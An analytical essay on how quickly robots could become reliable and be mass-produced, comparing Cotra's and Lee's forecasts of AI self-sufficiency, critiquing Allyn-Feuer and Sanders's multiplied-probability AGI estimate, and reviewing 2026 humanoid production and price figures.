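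A fleet of a million robots could collect plenty of data, but few companies will buy robots until the robots can do useful work, and the robots may need that data to learn the work. Goldberg describes this circular problem, and Google's experience illustrates it. According to Inference Magazine, Google built an "arm farm" where robots practised tasks around the clock, but later closed it.

Companies can escape the circle by starting with jobs that tolerate mistakes. A package-sorting robot that drops a parcel a few times an hour can still be worth using. Each job then provides data for similar ones, although data from sorting parcels may do little to help a robot wire a control cabinet.

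They can also pay for the data. At $20 an hour, 877 million hours of human demonstrations would cost about $17.5 billion in wages and occupy 420,000 full-time workers for a year. The largest technology companies could afford that, and recording people at jobs they already do would cost less. The 460 billion hours in the slow-learning example would cost about $9 trillion at $20 an hour, so only an enormous fleet of working robots or very cheap recording could supply them.

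The total recordings from working fleets can't keep doubling faster than the number of robots does. If both doubled every nine months, the pace Denain and Rivière assume for humanoid production by the end of 2027, reaching 99.9% success would take 4.2 years with an exponent of 1, 8.5 years with an exponent of 0.5, and 14 years with an exponent of 0.3. It would take longer if sales stalled because the robots weren't good enough.

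### How AGI could shorten the wait

An AGI could reduce the amount of real data that robots need by building better simulators, learning more from each example, or controlling the robots directly. A tenfold reduction would save the same 3.3 doublings as having ten times more data. Raising the exponent would save more if learning is currently slow.

Simulation can already produce data quickly. NVIDIA generated 780,000 simulated robot movements, equivalent to 6,500 hours of demonstrations, in 11 hours. In another study cited by *Physical AI*, fewer than 1,600 simulated examples were as useful as 200 real ones. At that ratio of about eight to one, NVIDIA's 11 hours of computing would replace about 800 hours of real data. But the ratio comes from four tasks in which the simulation closely matched the real setup, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for a task like plugging in a floppy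 cable.

Newer simulators learn physics from video instead of relying on equations that engineers write. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes one trained on 44,000 hours of people's everyday activities. The success rates it predicted for six versions of a robot's control model had a correlation of 0.995 with the real ones, according to *[Paper Notes] DreamDojo* (2026). That is promising for choosing between versions, but six is a small sample, and a simulator can rank versions correctly while misjudging how often each one fails. SureSim, a method that uses a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones, reduces the number of real trials needed by only 20% to 25%.

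Two other results suggest that robots can learn from fewer examples. In blind tests by the Toyota Research Institute, pretrained models needed three to five times less data for a new task than models trained only on that task. Zheng and colleagues report that their robot could adapt to a new task from a single demonstration, after a stage of training on closely matched human and robot recordings.

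Robots can learn from failure too. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models trained on human video to suggest how a robot could recover from its mistakes, then trained the robot on the corrections. Success on seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81% without human help. With an exponent of 0.3, cutting failures that much through data alone would take about 46 times as much. It isn't clear whether the method would work as well on the last 1% of failures, which are rarer and perhaps harder to diagnose.

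People learn physical skills from much less data than current robots do. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than a quarter of the hours in Generalist's dataset, and can learn most factory jobs in days or weeks. Evolution gave that person a head start and hands full of touch sensors, so an AI with today's robot hands might not match them, but it could probably learn much more efficiently than current robots do.

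Inference Magazine warns that automated researchers would improve robot learning more slowly than they improve AI itself, because they have to test new methods on real robots. For short tasks, the delay may not be serious. If each attempt lasts a minute, 100 robots could take just half an hour to complete the roughly 3,000 attempts needed to confirm 99.9% reliability. Testing whether a robot can assemble a whole machine would take much longer.

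Direct control would avoid most of the need for robot data, since an AGI could operate a robot much as a person does by remote control. Current models can't do this reliably. *Physical AI* describes systems such as GPT-6 Astra as useful for planning and diagnosing failures, but not yet established as replacements for the software that controls a robot's movements. But if language models keep getting better at robot control as fast as they did in late 2026, they could reach 99.9% much sooner than the data calculation implies.

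The date of AGI therefore matters most if robots learn slowly from data. If AGI arrives in 2030 and robots would have become reliable in 2032 without it, AGI can bring that date forward by at most two years. If robots would otherwise have needed until 2045, AGI could bring the date forward by as much as 15 years.

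## Forecasts in which robots decide the date

Cotra and Lee both think that within ten years AI could be intelligent enough to run every mine, factory and power station it depends on. Cotra thinks it will probably be running them by then, without human help. Lee thinks the earliest plausible date for that is 20 years away, largely because he expects good robots to take much longer than good AI.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra defines AI as self-sufficient when it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. Robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centres, then mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and build more power stations. Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years, and her median forecast is ten. Lee's median is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20%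 chance of never happening.

### Cotra's case for ten years

Cotra blames the shortcomings of today's humanoids more on weak AI than on weak hardware. She expects the automation of physical work to follow the same pattern as that of mental work. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs, but AI models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, from training on very broad data. She thinks general-purpose robots will learn mining, construction and repair in a similar way.

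Cotra also expects companies to automate chip production because it would be profitable. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, already can't supply as many as AI developers want. She doubts that, once AI is capable enough, regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay its adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

Some of her probability doesn't depend on robots. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop.

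### Lee's case for several decades

Lee's scepticism comes partly from reporting on simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's robots, wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour, delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still haven't spread that widely. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits held them back. A robot that could replace factory workers would probably attract much more investment, so the comparison may be too pessimistic.

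Humanoids are also much harder to build. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two per charge and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird.

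He expects companies to find it cheaper to use specialised machines for 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Those people would have to be in many places, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site.

Finally, AI might lack practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies would train AI on this knowledge while the workers were still there, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer is stronger for chip factories, where automation would be very profitable, than for the thousands of obscure suppliers they rely on.

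### How much of the disagreement is about scaling up

Lee's median forecast of 50 years includes a wait of 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and mass production. Suppose it takes 10 years after the prototype to reach 100 million robots and 20 years to reach a billion. His median then implies a prototype in 40 years if AI needs 100 million robots, or in 30 years if it needs a billion.

The next table keeps those prototype dates but replaces Lee's wait with the growth paths from Todd and from Denain and Rivière. The Denain and Rivière path uses their plausible range for the first three years and an assumed doubling of output every year after that.

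| Scale-up after the prototype | Years to 100 million | Years to 1 billion | Lee's median, years from now | Gap to Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 years |
| Todd, output doubling every year from 10,000 | 13 | 16 | 46–53 | 36–43 years |
| Denain and Rivière, extended | 6–7 | 9–10 | 39–47 | 29–37 years |
| Todd, with converted car factories | 4.4 | 5.6 | 36–44 | 26–34 years |

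Todd's fastest path removes only 6 to 14 years of the 40-year gap. If factories could make a billion robots overnight, the gap would still be 20 to 30 years. Subtracting a wait from a median is a rough method, but most of the disagreement is clearly about when a good enough robot will exist and whether AI could then manage without people.

The speed of the scale-up matters more to whether Cotra could be right. Her median leaves ten years for the whole process, so a 20-year scale-up would rule it out unless AI could do without robots. But her forecast may need fewer robots than the full scale-up would produce. She describes millions of robots sustaining an AI population of reasonable size, and on Denain and Rivière's path manufacturers would have made ten million within three to four years.

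The table counts every robot ever made, including those that have worn out. If output doubles every year and each robot lasts three years, seven-eighths of all the robots ever made still work, so it takes only two months longer to have a given number in service than to make that number in total. If each lasts one month, it takes about four years longer. The repair problems that worry Lee could therefore add years to the scale-up as well as delay the prototype.

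Lee's forecast is also less pessimistic about an industrial explosion than his median suggests. He gives no date for the start of one, but his reasoning allows it long before AI is self-sufficient. Output could still grow 20- to 100-fold with people doing the 1–5% of work he leaves to them, provided they can get to where they are needed. Lee expects companies to scale up production this way. He also thinks AI could direct a society of human workers a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably, though he guesses this would take tens of millions of people.

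### A forecast that multiplies ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of any robot body. They split this into ten steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed:

| Step | Chance by 2043 | Overall chance if this step were certain | Chance by 2100 |
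|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 0.67% | 85% |
| AGI learns faster than people | 40% | 1.00% | not needed |
| Running AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 2.50% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 0.67% | 90% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | 0.87% | 99% |
| No long delay from regulation | 70% | 0.57% | 90% |
| No long delay caused by AI | 90% | 0.44% | 95% |
| No long delay from war | 70% | 0.57% | 90% |
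| No long delay from pandemics | 90% | 0.44% | 95% |
| No long delay from depressions | 95% | 0.42% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.40%** | – | **41%** |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.40%. Raising the probability for robots from 0.6 to 1 would bring the total to 0.67%, or 1.67 times the original. Making cheap computing certain instead would bring it to 6.25 times the original.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the computing step such a low probability because they estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Binder uses 10¹⁵, which would cost about $2.50 an hour at the 2023 hardware prices in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper. Someone who accepts Binder's figure and expects AI software to be about as efficient as the brain should treat this step as nearly certain. That change alone would raise the forecast probability more than any change to the robot assumptions could.

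The 60% for robots comes from a short calculation. Of the $25 an hour, $10 pays for the body. Trucks last about 12,000 hours and computer-controlled milling machines about 30,000, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a robot lasts 20,000. At $10 an hour, it could cost up to $200,000. They also assume that AGI does a tenth of the world's work and that 80% of that work needs a body. Robots would then have to work 800 billion hours a year, and factories would have to make 40 million robots a year to replace those that wore out. If each robot worked 20 hours a day, about 110 million would be in service, close to Lee's lower figure.

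They considered the price plausible but worried more about scale, because Tesla took 13 years to go from its first car to making a million in a year. They also listed 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, at least 27 of which had proved too early. They still thought suitable robots were more likely than not by 2043, partly because AGI would speed up robotics and partly because wheeled robots could do many jobs.

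### What multiplication hides when AI and robots improve together

Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is fast or slow. If it is fast, good AI and good robots each have a 90% chance of arriving by 2043. If it is slow, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both cases, each has a 50% chance. The chance of getting both is 41%, which is the 50% chance of good AI multiplied by the 82% chance of good robots if good AI arrives. Multiplying the two 50% chances gives only 25%, which is too low because good AI and good robots tend to arrive together.

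Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. They cite the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assigning him a 50% chance at each of six stages and multiplying. A candidate who has survived five stages probably has a better than even chance in the sixth. They say they avoided this mistake by imagining a world already on track for AGI, and that some of their probabilities would otherwise have been much lower.

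It is hard to judge whether they went far enough, because nobody has experience of a world with cheap AGI. Cotra would presumably think a 40% chance of robots falling short in that world is too high, since she expects smarter AI to fix most of what is wrong with robots. Lee's forecast suggests a weaker link between AI progress and robot progress, because he can imagine AI being ready within ten years while robots take decades.

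The paper suggests that readers who think some steps are correlated keep the probability of the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing this for all five technical steps leaves the 16% for computing and the probabilities for the five possible delays. These multiply to 6%, which is 15 times the original forecast.

A separate problem is that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that five random numbers have an above-average sum by calculating the chance that all five are above average. That gives 1 in 32, when the right answer is 1 in 2. The critic argued that powerful AI might manage with existing robot bodies, while human-level AI might need cheap bodies much like ours. A single probability for "cheap, good robots" can't express this, because how good the robots have to be depends on the AI controlling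 them.

Sanders replied that existing robots couldn't do most human jobs even with human-level AI. He pointed out that many people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies rarely hire them. This is good evidence that robots in 2023 had problems that intelligence alone couldn't fix. The critic answered that he had been thinking of AI well beyond human level, and remote operators provide little evidence about what such AI could do.

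Another critic objected that the forecast includes events that might delay AGI, such as wars and depressions, but no surprises that might speed it up, such as an international race or a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI. Giving three such surprises a 5% chance each of putting AGI back on track raised the total probability to about 14%. The authors agreed that including these possibilities was reasonable and would produce much higher numbers.

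Sanders thought the deepest disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve itself. He conceded that if it did so rapidly, the probabilities he and Allyn-Feuer had given would look too low and too independent. They expected slower progress because early AGI would be expensive and unreliable, and would still have to wait for factories and real-world tests.

### The robot claims since then

Robot production has grown quickly. Cotra's argument assumed about 10,000 humanoids a year, and every published count for the first half of 2026 alone is higher. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's count for that half-year of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies. Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments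 from 28,000 to 50,000.

Production of some consumer robots is growing even faster. Zhang (2026), in *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, reports that the total output of China's PrimeBOT rose from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in 14 days. At that pace, it would make 130,000 a year. But the production figures are the company's own, and it sells the robots for homes, shops and education.

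Lee said that if the number of humanoids took off, "even if they're not amazing, that'll be a sign that I'm wrong". The growth so far should move him somewhat towards Cotra's view. He also wanted to see cheap, easily repaired robots taking over more work, but the evidence for that is weaker. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) concludes that production has outpaced proven demand and that reliability and cost are the next test. According to Tao and Zhang, a Chinese industry report described humanoids as in routine use, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes robots on trial factory lines.

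Cotra said that she would lengthen her forecast if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Success rates on robot benchmarks rose sharply in 2026, so it hasn't stagnated. She also wanted to track improvements in robot hands, but there is still no good measure of them.

The scale that worried Allyn-Feuer and Sanders now looks more achievable. Output would have to double every 21 months to grow from the latest rate of about 64,000 humanoids a year to 40 million by the start of 2043. Recently it has been doubling about every eight months.

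Prices have also fallen far below the $200,000 limit, at least for humanoids without hands fit for factory work. A robot that sells for $24,100, Unitree's average price in 2025, and works at a quarter of human speed would have to last about 9,600 hours to keep the cost of its body to $10 per hour of human-equivalent work. At 20 hours a day, this would take 16 months. By comparison, Figure's robots at BMW ran for about 1,250 hours.
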